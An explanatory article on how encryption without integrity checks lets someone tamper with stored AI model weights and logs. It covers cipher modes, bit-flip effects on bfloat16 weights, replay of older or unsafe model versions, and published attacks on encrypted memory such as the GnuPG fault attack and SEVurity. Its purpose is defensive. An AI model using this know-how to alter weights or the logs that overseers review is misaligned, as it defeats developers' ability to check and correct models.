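# Tampering with encrypted AI model weights and logs: what encryption leaves open without integrity checks

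## What do encryption and integrity checks each protect?

Encryption makes data unreadable without a secret key. An integrity check shows whether anybody has changed the data since its owner last approved it. AI developers have reason to want both for their models and for the logs that record the models' training, testing and use. The two are easy to confuse because some kinds of encryption include an integrity check, but the kinds most common on disks and in computer memory do not.

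Suppose a developer stores a finished model as one large file on encrypted storage. Someone who can write to that storage but does not have the key overwrites a few bytes of the file. They cannot read what they overwrote, and they do not know what the new bytes will become when the developer's server decrypts them. What would the developer notice when the server loads the file the next day?

If someone alters an encrypted model file, loading it may well trigger no error, at least at first. Storage encryption without an integrity check decrypts the altered bytes into different bytes without reporting a problem, and the file format may not catch the change either. Hugging Face's *safetensors*, a common format for model files, starts with eight bytes that give the length of a header. The header is text that gives the name, number type, shape and position of each array of numbers, and the numbers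 themselves follow, end to end. The format description lists no checksum and warns that the library does not check the values, so even infinities and "not a number" markers can sit in a valid file. Damage to the header would probably stop the load, because the software has to parse it, but if the damage is in the numbers, the server loads a slightly different model.

The developer might still notice tampering later, when somebody tests the model. In *AI Integrity*, a policy report on secret changes to AI systems, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) expect crude tampering to show up quickly. Random noise across a model's numbers sharply raises its loss (a measure of how badly it predicts), and developers would see the jump because they routinely save snapshots during training and record the loss at each one. Banerjee and Aarne therefore rank direct tampering below the poisoning of training data. Their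 reasoning is fair for large changes, but only if somebody measures the loss of the altered copy after the change and the old records are sound. Protecting the model therefore depends partly on protecting the logs. Banerjee and Aarne worry more about an attacker who swaps in a whole poisoned model, and against that they recommend cryptographic checks, namely signed snapshots and regular comparison of the running model with a reference value.

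### The terms

*Plaintext* is data in readable form, and *ciphertext* is the same data after encryption. A *key* is the secret value used to convert one into the other. NIST's *Recommendation for Key Management* (2025), a draft from the US standards agency, compares keys to the combination of a safe, whose strength no longer matters once an adversary knows the combination.

Most encryption of stored data uses a *block cipher*, which NIST's *Guideline for Using Crypto Standards* defines as a reversible mapping, controlled by a key, from strings of bits of a fixed length to strings of the same length. AES, the usual choice, handles 16 bytes at a time. A model file is billions of times longer, so engineers need a rule for applying the cipher repeatedly. This rule, called the *mode*, determines what altered ciphertext decrypts to.

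A *hash* is a short, fixed-length value computed from data of any length. You cannot reconstruct the data from its hash, and nobody can feasibly find two inputs with the same hash. But computing a hash takes no key, so if the hash is stored next to the file, someone who can replace the file can also replace the hash.

A *message authentication code* (MAC) can reveal tampering that encryption alone can miss. It is a short tag computed from the data and a secret key. Anyone who has the key can both create and check tags. A *digital signature* separates these two abilities. The owner creates the tag with a private key, and anyone can check it with the matching public key, but nobody can sign with the public key.

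Encryption protects confidentiality, which means that information does not reach people who have no right to it. Integrity checks are meant to reveal whether anyone has changed the data without authorisation. NIST counts insertion, deletion and substitution as changes. It warns that non-cryptographic checks are useful against accidental changes but should not be relied on against deliberate ones. This applies to the ordinary error detection in disks and memory chips, because an attacker can compute the matching check value just as the hardware does.

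*Freshness* means that the data is the current version. Integrity checks alone don't guarantee this. NIST's online glossary describes *integrity authentication* as assurance that data has not changed since someone created its MAC or signature, so an old version with its own old tag still passes. For example, someone could secretly restore a model that the developer had replaced because it was unsafe. Security engineers call this *replay* or *rollback*.

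### Model weights as stored numbers

A neural network computes its output by multiplying and adding its inputs with a very large set of numbers. Training sets these numbers, called *weights*, and people cannot proofread them. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) describes weights as the learnable parameters that encode a model's core capabilities, and treats them as an AI company's most valuable assets. The report is still a standard reference, but it covers only theft, copying and mimicry. It describes integrity as important but leaves it out of scope. Banerjee and Aarne complain that nobody has written an equivalent report for integrity that maps the threats and defines graded levels of defence.

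On disk a weight is a few bits. The most common format in the training of large language models, according to Lin, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *ZipCCL*, is bfloat16, which Llama 3, Qwen and Mistral all use. It has 16 bits: one for the sign, eight for the exponent and seven for the fraction. The value is

(−1)^sign × 2^(exponent − 127) × 1.fraction

where the fraction bits are binary digits after the point. For the weight 0.15625 the sign bit is 0, the exponent field holds 124 and the fraction bits are 0100000, which stand for a quarter. That gives 2⁻³ × 1.25 = 0.15625. The exponent sets the rough size of the number, and the fraction fills in the detail, to between two and three decimal digits.

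Bfloat16 has eight exponent bits, as ordinary 32-bit numbers do, so it covers the same range, up to about 10³⁸. *A Study of BFLOAT16 for Deep Learning Training* (2019), by researchers at Intel and Facebook, found that models trained in this format reached the same results in the same number of steps as with 32-bit numbers. Real weights use very little of the range. They roughly follow a bell curve, and when Lin and colleagues sampled from such a curve, seven of the 256 possible exponents accounted for 97.5% of the samples. The format does not enforce this pattern, so a file can validly contain a weight of 10³⁰, even though that value would be absurd in a trained model.

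For running a finished model, engineers often shrink the weights further, to small integers. This is *quantization*. Kurt (2026), in *Which Quantization Should I Use?*, gives the general recipe as used in llama.cpp, a program for running models on ordinary computers. For a weight w, a scale s and an offset z, the stored integer q and the recovered weight ŵ are

q = round(w / s) + z, limited to the integers available, and ŵ = s × (q − z).

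The program's 8-bit format drops the offset. It divides the weights into blocks, typically of 32, and stores one scale for each block and one signed byte for each weight. With a scale of 0.002, the weight 0.15625 is stored as 78, because 0.15625 / 0.002 = 78.125, and multiplying 78 by the scale gives 0.156. The error is at most half the scale unless the weight was too large for the block's range, and Kurt describes the results as very close to those of the 16-bit original.

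Randomly changing bits in an 8-bit integer weight always produces another 8-bit integer, and nearly every bit pattern in bfloat16 is an ordinary number. Such changes are therefore harder to spot than random changes to the letters in a contract, which a reader would notice at once. One 16-byte AES block holds eight bfloat16 weights or sixteen 8-bit weights.

### Where the copies lie

The file sizes follow from these formats. *Breaking the Ice* (2026), a study of how long models take to start, gives the example of a model with 1.8 billion parameters at two bytes each, which takes up about 3.6 GB. *FlashBoot* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters in an 805 GB file, or about four bits per parameter. Most of this model must therefore already be in a format smaller than eight bits.

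A model in service exists in several places at once. The model file is kept in long-term storage, often with snapshots from earlier in training. A server loads the file over a network into host memory, the ordinary memory of its main processor. It then copies the model into the memory of the accelerators, the chips (usually GPUs) that do the arithmetic.

Some model weights can stay in host memory for as long as the model runs. *Memory Offloading for Large Language Model Inference with Latency SLO Guarantees* (2025) contrasts servers that have several terabytes of host memory with GPUs such as Nvidia's A100, which has 80 GB. When a model is too big for the GPUs, operators can leave part of it in host memory and send pieces to the GPUs as the computation needs them, so those weights cross the link repeatedly.

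The bytes also change between the disk and the GPUs. Zhu and colleagues spread DeepSeek-V4-Pro over four GPUs and counted 217 GB on each, or 868 GB in total, which is more than the file on disk. The software copies some weights to all four GPUs and rearranges the rest into a layout that suits the chips. To save time, their system rearranges the weights once, in advance, which creates another version of the model to look after. A hash of the original file therefore won't match the prepared version or the data in the GPUs.

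A service loads its weights repeatedly: at first start, when demand rises, when it wakes from an idle period and when a machine fails. Increasingly, the new copy comes from another GPU instead of storage. Zhu and colleagues copy a loaded model from GPU to GPU, down a chain in which each machine reads from the one before, and start a rack of replicas in about a third of a second. Any fault in the first copy would pass to all the others, and a check that ran only when the file left the disk would miss a fault that arose later. NIST's *data integrity* entry covers data in storage, during processing and in transit, which for weights includes every stage of loading and copying.

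### The logs

A log is a running record of events, which people mostly read after something has gone wrong. AI developers keep several kinds. Training logs hold the loss at each snapshot. Banerjee and Aarne would like them to also include the settings, random seeds and batches of data behind each step, along with the weights before and after it, though they concede that this much detail would probably create major storage bottlenecks. Access logs record who opened or changed a file. Evaluation records give the results of tests on each version of a model, and deployment records should add who approved its release, what testing came first and how the model was meant to behave.

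The last kind has grown with the use of AI agents, models that carry out long tasks with little supervision. Banerjee and Aarne recommend logging all of an AI system's interactions and outputs for human review, with most attention to sensitive operations. Such a log may be the only account of what an agent did overnight. Logs pass through much the same places as weights, from the memory of the machine that writes them, across a network, to storage. Unlike a finished model's weights, which are fixed numbers, logs are text that keeps growing.

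### Readers and writers

Cryptographers distinguish a *passive* adversary, who only reads, from an *active* one, who also writes. *Fault Attacks on Encrypted General Purpose Compute Platforms* (Buhren, Gueron and colleagues, 2016) applies this distinction to computer memory. A thief with a stolen laptop can read its memory, for instance by plugging a device into a port that copies the memory directly. If the computer encrypts its memory, the thief gets only ciphertext, but a device that can read memory this way can usually write to it too.

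Encryption makes tampering harder because the attacker knows neither what data he is changing nor what it will become on decryption. Buhren and colleagues call such an attacker doubly blind. They describe the hope that he might be able to do so little that designers can leave out integrity checks, whose tags they expected to take up more than 20% extra memory. They saw no way to prove or disprove this, so they tested it. They emulated in software a memory encryption feature that the chip maker AMD had announced, corrupted the encrypted memory of the program GnuPG while it was signing a message, and recovered the user's private key despite these limits. GnuPG's own check on finished signatures was switched off, which is not the default.

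A single wrong number in a signing program's calculation can reveal the key. A network of a trillion weights might work much as before with a few of them wrong, and a log differs from both. Attackers have done harm by writing to encrypted memory that they could neither read nor set to contents of their choice. Could someone with the same limited access to an AI developer's encrypted weights or logs do similar harm? And what must message authentication codes, signatures and tamper-evident logs add so that the developer finds out?

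## What happens to the data when ciphertext is altered?

How much control an attacker has over the decrypted data when he alters ciphertext depends on the encryption mode, such as CTR, CBC, XTS or wide-block encryption. In some modes he can flip exactly the bits he chooses. In others he can only scramble 16 bytes, or a whole disk sector, without controlling the result. None of these modes reports an error when the ciphertext has been altered.

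Their formulas share one operation, *exclusive or* (XOR, written ⊕). It compares two strings of bits position by position and gives 1 where they differ and 0 where they agree. XORing a string with the same value twice restores it, so a cipher can mix in a secret value and later remove it.

### CTR: the attacker flips the bits he wants

In CTR (counter) mode the plaintext never passes through the block cipher. The cipher encrypts a counter instead, one number for each 16-byte block, and the outputs form a long random-looking string called the keystream, K. Encryption is then

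C = P ⊕ K

and decryption is P = C ⊕ K. Other stream ciphers work the same way but produce the keystream differently. If an attacker XORs a pattern Δ into the ciphertext, decryption gives P ⊕ Δ, because K cancels out. Each bit he flips in the ciphertext flips the same bit of the plaintext and no other.

A bfloat16 weight of 0.5 has a sign bit of 0, an exponent field of 01111110 (126), and fraction bits that are all 0, so its value is 2^(126 − 127) = 2⁻¹. If the attacker flips the top exponent bit, the field becomes 11111110 (254) and the weight becomes 2^(254 − 127) = 2¹²⁷, about 1.7 × 10³⁸. This is a valid bfloat16 number, and every other weight in the file stays the same.

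To alter a weight this way, an attacker has to know where it is stored, but he needs neither the key nor the weight's value. If he knows the value, he can work out the pattern that turns it into any number he chooses. Someone with a plaintext copy of the model could do this to every weight.

Rogaway (2011), in *Evaluation of Some Blockcipher Modes of Operation*, a review for the Japanese government, reports that the designers of XTS dismissed CTR for disks because flipping a bit of the ciphertext flips the same bit of the plaintext. He still calls CTR usually the best and most modern choice when privacy is the only aim. CTR hides data very well but does nothing to protect it from changes. AES-GCM, a widely used form of authenticated encryption, also encrypts in CTR mode and relies on its tag to detect tampering.

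### CBC: one block of noise, then chosen flips

CBC (cipher block chaining) mixes each block of plaintext with the ciphertext of the block before it. With E for the block cipher and D for its inverse,

Cᵢ = E(Pᵢ ⊕ Cᵢ₋₁) and Pᵢ = D(Cᵢ) ⊕ Cᵢ₋₁.

The first block has no predecessor, so it uses an extra value called the initialization vector.

In CBC mode, each ciphertext block affects two blocks of plaintext. If an attacker XORs Δ into Cᵢ, Pᵢ decrypts to noise, Pᵢ₊₁ changes by exactly Δ, and later blocks are unchanged. In a file of bfloat16 weights, the attacker could turn 0.5 into 2¹²⁷, but only by randomising the eight weights in the block before. The attacker might avoid that damage when changing the first block. Mouha and Dworkin (2023) point out in *Report on the Block Cipher Modes of Operation* that flipping bits of the initialization vector flips the same bits of the first plaintext block,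 so the vector needs its own protection.

An attacker can often accept the damage that altering CBC ciphertext does to nearby data. *AES-CBC + Elephant diffuser* (Ferguson, 2006) explains the design of BitLocker, Microsoft's disk encryption, and rejects plain CBC for it. A program contains thousands of functions, and an attacker can change the instructions at the start of one if he accepts damage to whatever lies just before it. Ferguson thought such an attack should be relatively easy.

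The block of noise does not reliably reveal tampering, even if engineers add an ordinary checksum to the data before encrypting it. Engineers used to believe that it would. Version 1.5 of SSH, a protocol for logging in to remote computers, relied on such a checksum, and an attack got past it. Mouha and Dworkin also cite a proof by Jutla that attacks of this kind always exist for a class of modes that includes CTR and CBC. They conclude that nobody should use these modes without a cryptographic integrity check such as a MAC.

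### XTS: sixteen unpredictable bytes

XTS removes the chosen flips. The standards body IEEE published it in 2007 for storage devices, and Brož and Sedláček (2025), in *XTS mode revisited*, name BitLocker, VeraCrypt, Cryptsetup and self-encrypting drives among the systems that adopted it. Each 16-byte block goes through the formula

C = E(P ⊕ T) ⊕ T

where T, the *tweak*, is a secret value that depends on the block's location. For block j of sector N, the software encrypts the number N with a second key and multiplies the result by αʲ. Here α is a fixed element of a finite field, and each multiplication by it takes only a shift and sometimes an XOR, so moving from one block to the next is cheap.

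To decrypt a ciphertext block C, the software XORs it with T, applies the inverse cipher and XORs the result with T again. If an attacker changes even one bit of C, the inverse cipher gets a different input and its output has no predictable relation to the old one, so all 16 bytes of the plaintext block are scrambled. Neighbouring blocks don't change, because decrypting them doesn't involve C.

The attacker can therefore no longer choose to change the weight of 0.5 to 2¹²⁷. Any change to the block replaces all eight weights with random bit patterns, and the chance that the 0.5 becomes exactly 2¹²⁷ is 1 in 65,536. Some other large value is much more likely, because half of all bfloat16 patterns have a top exponent bit of 1, which means a magnitude of at least 2 (or an infinity or "not a number").

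The spread of damage also makes ordinary error correction less effective. *MILR* (Ponader, Kundu and Solihin, 2020) studied neural networks in encrypted memory, including an Intel scheme that uses XTS. Error-correcting memory is designed for one or two wrong bits in a word. If it misses a single wrong ciphertext bit, decryption produces many wrong bits within the same few weights, which the usual codes can't repair.

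The main complaint about XTS has been that altering the ciphertext may damage only sixteen bytes. Ferguson had already examined LRW, an earlier mode with the same property, and gave the example of a security setting stored as the character "1". If the setting starts a block, a random change has a 1 in 65,536 chance of producing the two bytes that mean "0". Rogaway reports that Ferguson and his colleague Bharadwaj later made similar comments to NIST about XTS. They sketched how someone could alter an encrypted program so that, with reasonable probability, it decrypted to a program with a security hole instead of one that crashed.

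An attacker could also control the result in the rare case that two blocks under the same keys have the same value of P ⊕ T. An attacker who knew of the match and could get their own data encrypted at one of the two locations could set the other block to any plaintext. The chance that such a pair exists among n blocks is roughly n²/2¹²⁸, which is about one in a trillion (2⁻⁴⁰) for 256 TiB of data and far smaller for a single 805 GB model file. A draft revision of the IEEE standard proposed capping the data under one pair of keys at between 1 TiB and 256 TiB. Because the cap would put most existing implementations in breach of the standard, Brož and Sedláček wanted reasons for it, though they did not reject it outright.

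### Wide-block encryption: the whole sector scrambles

A *wide-block* cipher treats an entire sector as one block. If an attacker changes one bit of ciphertext, all 4,096 bytes of a typical sector decrypt to unpredictable values. This affects 2,048 bfloat16 weights, compared with eight when the cipher uses 16-byte blocks.

With a wide-block cipher, an attacker can still choose which sector to scramble, and the software still decrypts the result without an error. Rogaway agrees with the cryptographer Shai Halevi that XTS and wide-block ciphers differ only in degree. But he adds that a difference in degree can determine which attacks work in practice, because it is harder to do something useful with a change that also turns 4,080 other bytes to noise. Rogaway expected XTS to run about twice as fast as EME2, a wide-block design, but wrote that he would probably still steer a company making a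 disk-encryption product away from XTS and towards a wide-block scheme. He also complained that nobody had defined what security XTS was supposed to provide.

### Poor-man's authentication

A MAC would detect the alteration, but Ferguson explains why he could not fit one in. Disks and operating systems exchange data in sectors whose size is a power of two, and the ciphertext has to fit exactly where the plaintext was. Storing each 512-byte sector and its tag in 1,024 bytes would halve the usable disk space. If one sector in 16 held tags, each write would involve a second sector, and the user could lose 14 other sectors of data if the power failed at the wrong moment. Switching on encryption for a disk already in use would also be extremely complicated.

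Ferguson was left with what he calls *poor-man's authentication*, which means encrypting the data and trusting that changes to the ciphertext won't lead to sensible changes in the plaintext. If an attacker alters an encrypted program, the hope is that it crashes before doing anything the attacker wants. Ferguson says he dislikes this compromise.

Scrambling protects best against tampering when each change to the ciphertext scrambles as much data as possible, so Niels Ferguson wanted BitLocker to use a cipher that encrypted a whole disk sector as one block. The candidates needed two AES encryptions per block, were patented and had been little studied. He chose CBC with a *diffuser*, a mixing step that spreads any change across the sector and takes about half as much computation as AES. Microsoft later dropped the diffuser, and since Windows 10 BitLocker has used XTS by default, which works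 on 16-byte blocks, much smaller than Ferguson had wanted.

NIST accepted XTS for the same practical reason. Dworkin (2010), in *Recommendation for Block Cipher Modes of Operation* (SP 800-38E), states that XTS does not authenticate data because its designers wanted encryption that did not make the data longer. He adds, correctly, that without authentication or access control, XTS protects better against unauthorised manipulation than the other approved confidentiality-only modes, such as CTR and CBC. NIST (2023) gave a similar reason for keeping XTS, which is that some storage devices have no room for tags. Model files don't have this constraint, because a tag of 16 or 32 bytes takes up practically no space next to an 805 GB file.

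Poor-man's authentication also depends on tampering causing a visible failure. A scrambled program may crash, but a scrambled weight is still a number, so it may not cause one. An alternative is for software to check whether the decrypted data looks random. Kounavis, Durham and colleagues at Intel tried this on ordinary memory contents in *Implicit Data Integrity*. Their method uses a wide-block cipher, so any change to the ciphertext scrambles a whole 64-byte line of memory. It then checks the decrypted line for patterns that random data almost never has, such as many equal bytes. At a setting where a corrupted line would pass about once in two billion tries, 91% of lines from client machines and 84% of those from servers had enough of a pattern to qualify. The rest would need a MAC or something similar.

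Seven exponent values cover 97.5% of the bfloat16 weights that Lin and colleagues sampled. Suppose a server accepted a 16-byte block only if all eight of its exponents were among those seven. A random block would pass about once in three trillion tries, but nearly one genuine block in five would fail, so a usable test would have to be looser. It would also miss a flipped fraction bit under CTR, because the exponent stays the same. An exponent check might catch scrambled blocks in XTS, but it can't replace a MAC.

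### NIST's current work

NIST approves XTS only for confidentiality, and its draft revision of SP 800-38E keeps that restriction. The agency released the draft on September 3, 2026 and took comments until October 16, according to its *XTS-AES Mode on Storage Devices* (2026). The draft adopts the 2025 edition of the IEEE standard and clarifies the limits on how much data one set of keys may protect.

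Wide-block encryption has no general NIST standard yet, although IEEE has standardised two wide-block modes and Android offers another, Adiantum, for devices without AES instructions. NIST's *PRE-DRAFT Call for Comments* (2025) proposes three wide-block modes, which the agency calls *accordions* because they take input of varying length. All three would be variants of HCTR2, a design from Google that hashes the data, encrypts it and hashes it again. The uses NIST lists include storage encryption and, if the software encodes the input suitably, authenticated encryption. In 2026 NIST was still proposing to develop the accordions.

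In the long run, Brož and Sedláček would also prefer a wide-block mode when the ciphertext can't be longer than the plaintext. They call authenticated encryption a strong candidate for devices with room for tags.

### Old data in its own place

Because the tweak T depends on location, an attacker can't usefully move XTS blocks around. If they copy a block from sector 5 to sector 9, the software decrypts it with the tweak for sector 9 and gets noise. This is an advantage over CBC, where a run of blocks copied to another sector decrypts correctly except for the first block.

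But T does not depend on time, so XTS does not prevent replay. If a developer overwrites a file of weights in the same sectors under the same keys, an attacker who kept the old ciphertext can write it back. Because the keys and T have not changed, the old weights decrypt correctly, with no noise for a test to detect. In XTS, the attacker can restore individual 16-byte blocks, leaving a mixture of old and new weights. With a wide-block cipher, the attacker must restore at least a whole sector, which also decrypts correctly.

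CTR mode is worse here if its counter depends only on location, because the old and new versions then share a keystream. Anyone who XORs the two ciphertexts gets the XOR of the two plaintexts, so an attacker can learn something about the data as well as restore the old version.

An attacker needs access at two different times to put old data back. Many disk-encryption products assume that an attacker sees the disk only once, as a laptop thief usually does. Brož and Sedláček consider this assumption too narrow because people often keep encrypted disk images in the cloud, where an attacker may be able to read and write them repeatedly. The attacker also needs an earlier version to restore, which exists for a snapshot that the training software keeps replacing but not for a finished model that nobody ever overwrites.

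### Secrecy and integrity as separate properties

Cryptographers once tended to think that good encryption might also resist tampering. In 2000, Mihir Bellare and Chanathip Namprempre's *Authenticated Encryption* set out precisely how secrecy and integrity relate.

Cryptographers define secrecy and *ciphertext integrity* as games that the attacker should lose. To test secrecy, the attacker submits two messages of equal length and receives the encryption of one of them. He may also have any other messages encrypted. The scheme keeps its data secret if he can only guess which of the two was encrypted. To test ciphertext integrity, he again collects as many ciphertexts as he likes, then has to produce a new one that the decryption software accepts. The scheme has integrity if he practically never succeeds.

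CTR mode keeps data secret if its counter never repeats, but it provides no integrity. An attacker can forge a ciphertext on the first attempt because the software accepts every ciphertext, including a random one. CBC, XTS and wide-block ciphers, as used in disk encryption, also accept every ciphertext. A MAC on a readable file provides integrity without secrecy.

*Non-malleability* lies between these properties. In slides for a NIST workshop, Mouha and Dworkin describe it in terms of whether an attacker can modify a ciphertext so that it decrypts to a related plaintext. A wide-block cipher prevents this within a sector, since any change gives an unrelated result. The slides draw an arrow from non-malleability to integrity, which is looser than Bellare and Namprempre's account. Bellare and Namprempre proved that a scheme can accept forgeries even if it keeps its secrets from an attacker who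 may have other ciphertexts decrypted. However, a scheme that passes the basic secrecy test and has ciphertext integrity also keeps its secrets from that stronger attacker. This is one reason designers now prefer to combine secrecy and integrity. TLS 1.3, the current version of the protocol that secures web traffic, dropped every mode that offers only confidentiality.

Ciphertext integrity does not guarantee freshness. Its security definition counts only a new ciphertext as a forgery, so replacing the current ciphertext with an older one that the owner's software produced does not qualify.

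## What have attacks on encrypted computer memory shown?

In two experiments published in 2016, researchers broke into a locked computer and recovered a private signing key by corrupting encrypted memory that they could not read. Neither system checked the integrity of its memory. Processor makers have since added protections, mostly against hostile software on the same machine. In the server processors that Intel and AMD sell today, these protections do not stop someone with physical access to the hardware from putting old data back into memory.

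### Why encryption alone seemed enough

An attacker can scramble encrypted memory without being able to read it or choose the resulting values. Branco and Gueron (2016) named this *blinded random block corruption* in *Blinded random corruption attacks*. The attacker benefits only if the computer happens to do something useful to him with the scrambled data.

Branco and Gueron point out that encryption alone offers no theoretical guarantee of integrity, and they showed that it can also fail in practice. They used blind corruption to gain administrator privileges on a locked system. Their attack relies on the strong assumption that the attacker can read and write any part of the memory. A computer that blocks such access doesn't face the same risk, but they note that blocking it isn't always possible or desirable.

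Blind corruption can work because programs often treat many values alike. In Ferguson's example of a security setting, a random change had a 1 in 65,536 chance of producing the two bytes that mean "0". If a program instead treats any two-byte value except zero as a "yes", a random change gives a "yes" 65,535 times out of 65,536, and the attacker doesn't need to know which value it produced.

*Blinded Random Block Corruptions*, a 2017 talk at the security conference TROOPERS, applied the idea to cloud computing. Cloud providers run many customers' *virtual machines* on one physical computer, under a program called the *hypervisor*. If each virtual machine has its own memory key, the hypervisor can't decipher a customer's memory, but it can still write to it. In the demonstration, a cloud administrator used blind corruption to log in to a customer's virtual machine. He could then read the customer's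 data, so without an integrity check, the encryption failed to keep the data secret.

### The GnuPG experiment

Buhren and colleagues targeted RSA signing, a calculation in which practically any wrong value helps the attacker. An RSA key is built from two secret prime numbers, p and q, whose product n is public. Anyone who learns either prime can work out the private key. To sign a message, most software calculates once modulo p and once modulo q (keeping only the remainder after division by each prime), then combines the two results. This is about four times faster than working with n directly.

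If p is wrong in memory, one half of the calculation goes wrong and the other stays right. The faulty signature s′ then differs from the correct signature s by a multiple of q, but almost certainly not by a multiple of p. Therefore

gcd(s′ − s, n) = q

where gcd is the greatest common divisor, which a computer finds almost instantly. Boneh, DeMillo and Lipton described this weakness in 1997.

The attacker doesn't need to control the error, as an example with small numbers shows. Suppose p = 5 and q = 11, so n = 55, and the correct signature is 17, which leaves a remainder of 6 when divided by 11. The other numbers below 55 with the same remainder are 6, 28, 39 and 50, which differ from 17 by 11, 11, 22 and 33. Whichever of them is the faulty signature, the greatest common divisor of the difference and 55 is 11.

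Buhren and colleagues built their imitation of AMD's memory encryption into Linux. It encrypted a program's writable memory whenever the program was paused and decrypted it before the program ran again. The attacker could run an ordinary program on the victim's laptop, without administrator rights, and write to the laptop's memory from a second computer through a FireWire port. The attacker had no encryption key and did not rely on a flaw in the Linux kernel.

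The imitation encrypted data in 4,096-byte units, while Buhren and colleagues understood AMD's design to use 64-byte units. They argue that this difference doesn't affect their result, because the number of wrong bits in p doesn't matter. They are right about the arithmetic, but an attacker has to aim more precisely when the unit is smaller.

The attack worked only if the attacker had both a correct and a faulty signature of the same message. GnuPG includes the time in seconds in what it signs, so the two signatures had to be made in quick succession. The attacker also had to corrupt p after GnuPG had loaded it and before GnuPG finished the signature. He detected that moment from traces GnuPG left in the processor's cache, a small, fast memory that programs share.

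The location of p in memory was harder to find, because it changes each time GnuPG runs. In a separate test, Buhren and colleagues had GnuPG print the real location and compared it with their prediction. With the best settings, they were right in about 55 to 60% of runs. That figure counts correct predictions, not recovered keys. When the prediction was wrong, the attacker corrupted something else, and GnuPG sometimes crashed.

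The attack also worked only because the researchers had switched off GnuPG's default check on new signatures, which is possible in version 1 but not in version 2. OpenSSL, another widely used cryptographic library, always checks, and repeats the calculation by the slower method if it finds an error. Checking takes little time because verifying an RSA signature is much faster than making one. Buhren and colleagues thought that a variant of their attack could work against two other signature schemes with GnuPG's default settings, but they did not carry it out. The variant would require a certain bit pattern in the corrupted value.

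Some of the other weaknesses that the attack used are also harder to exploit now. Ordinary Linux users can no longer see the address information that the attacker relied on, and many computers can block outside devices from writing to arbitrary memory. The experiment is best read as proof that blind corruption can work, and Buhren and colleagues claim little more than that. They concede that encryption made the attack much more complex, but conclude that nobody can rule out such attacks and that memory encryption should include integrity protection despite the overhead.

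### SEVurity: changes that were no longer blind

In 2016, AMD introduced Secure Encrypted Virtualization (SEV), which encrypts each virtual machine's memory with its own key to protect it from the hypervisor. A 2017 extension, SEV-ES, also encrypts the contents of the processor's registers, the small stores that hold the numbers in use, whenever a virtual machine pauses.

Neither version stored a tag for the data in memory. AMD relied instead on what Ferguson calls poor-man's authentication, using an address-dependent tweak meant to scramble any block an attacker moved.

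In *SEVurity*, Wilke, Wichelmann and colleagues (2020) got past this protection by reusing ciphertext that the virtual machine had produced. They found that the tweaks on AMD's chips came from a fixed set of 16-byte constants that they could calculate, each a repeated four-byte pattern. This let them predict what a block would decrypt to at a different address. Starting from a few megabytes of memory whose contents they knew, they inserted and ran code of their choice in a virtual machine protected by SEV-ES.

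This attack is much stronger than blind corruption because the attacker knew what he was copying and what it would become. He needed control of the hypervisor, but SEV was supposed to protect against an attacker with that control. Earlier attacks on SEV also needed control over the virtual machine's input and output, such as its network traffic, and that control is easier to notice.

AMD had meanwhile moved to a mode that applies the tweak both before and after encryption, as XTS does. Wilke and colleagues broke this mode too, because its tweaks were just as predictable. They mainly blame the lack of integrity protection and argue that only a proper integrity scheme can fully prevent their attacks. Less predictable tweaks would have made moved blocks harder to exploit, but an attacker could still have scrambled blocks or restored old ones.

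### SGX: a tree of counters

Intel's existing design, Software Guard Extensions (SGX), already dealt with all of this, but only for small amounts of memory. SGX creates a *trusted execution environment*, in which hardware isolates a computation from the machine's owner and can produce a signed report, called an *attestation*, that proves which software is running.

Wang, Kotra and colleagues, in *Counter-light Memory Encryption* (2024), explain how the first version of SGX protected its memory. Each 64-byte block had a counter that went up with each write. The processor used the counter and the block's address to encrypt the block in CTR mode, so writing the same data again gave a different ciphertext. Because CTR mode lets an attacker flip chosen bits, each block also had a 56-bit MAC.

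The MAC alone could not stop replay, because an attacker could restore an old block along with its old counter and MAC. SGX therefore protected the counters too. It grouped them, eight at a time, under a higher counter with its own MAC, and repeated this at each level up to a single root counter inside the processor. Each write raised a counter at every level. To replay a block, an attacker would have to replay every counter above it, including the root, which he could not reach. Engineers call this structure an *integrity tree*. It is related to the Merkle tree, which uses hashes instead of counters.

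The tree made memory slower, because the processor often had to fetch several counters to read or write one block. Early SGX programs had at most 96 MB of storage available, according to *OBELIX* (Wichelmann, Rabich and colleagues, 2025). DeepSeek-V4-Pro's 805 GB model file is more than 8,000 times that size.

When cloud customers wanted to protect whole virtual machines, chip makers dropped the counters. This let later designs cover far more memory but left them without protection against physical replay. Wang and colleagues found that even without counters, encryption slowed programs that access memory at scattered addresses by an average of 9% on an Intel server processor.

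### SEV-SNP and TDX: ownership and short tags

AMD responded to attacks such as SEVurity with SEV-SNP, which keeps a table of who owns each page of memory. According to XCA's *Mior* (2026), a research group's account of an attack on SEV-SNP, encryption keeps the data confidential in this design and the table protects its integrity. The processor blocks the hypervisor from writing to a page that belongs to a virtual machine, so the design needs no tag to stop the hypervisor from scrambling, moving or replaying the data. But the table controls only requests that pass through the processor. If somebody changes the data on its way to the memory chips, the processor has no tag to detect the change.

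Intel's counterpart, Trust Domain Extensions (TDX), marks each 64-byte line of memory with an ownership bit and can add a MAC. Intel's white paper *Intel Trust Domain Extensions* describes a design in which the processor computes a 256-bit value and keeps only 28 bits as the tag. A random change would pass about once in 268 million tries. A failed check shuts down the virtual machine. Without that shutdown, an attacker could keep guessing, and the 28-bit tag would be weak.

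The tag is short because Intel stores it in space that the memory otherwise uses for error correction. The MAC therefore takes no extra memory, but it leaves less room for repairing accidental errors. *Intel Architecture Memory Protections for Confidential Computing* (2026) gives the tag's length as 28 bits in some places and 29 in others. It also describes two TDX modes: *logical integrity*, which relies on the ownership bit without the MAC, and *cryptographic integrity*, which uses both.

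Intel's TDX lets the hypervisor overwrite a line of memory that belongs to a virtual machine, whereas AMD's table prevents the write. Under TDX, the overwrite changes the line's ownership bit, and the processor reports the damage when the virtual machine next reads the line.

Intel sets out what it expects the two modes to protect against:

| Threat | Logical integrity | Cryptographic integrity |
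|---|---|---|
| Software reads the data | Yes | Yes |
| Software alters the data | Yes | Yes |
| Software puts old data back | Yes | Yes |
| Physical attacker reads the data | Partly | Partly |
| Physical attacker alters the data | No | Partly |
| Physical attacker puts old data back | No | No |

The last row follows from the MAC's inputs, which are the ciphertext, a value derived from the address, the ownership bit and a secret key. None of these records when the processor wrote the data, so an old line with its old tag passes the check at its original address as long as the key stays the same.

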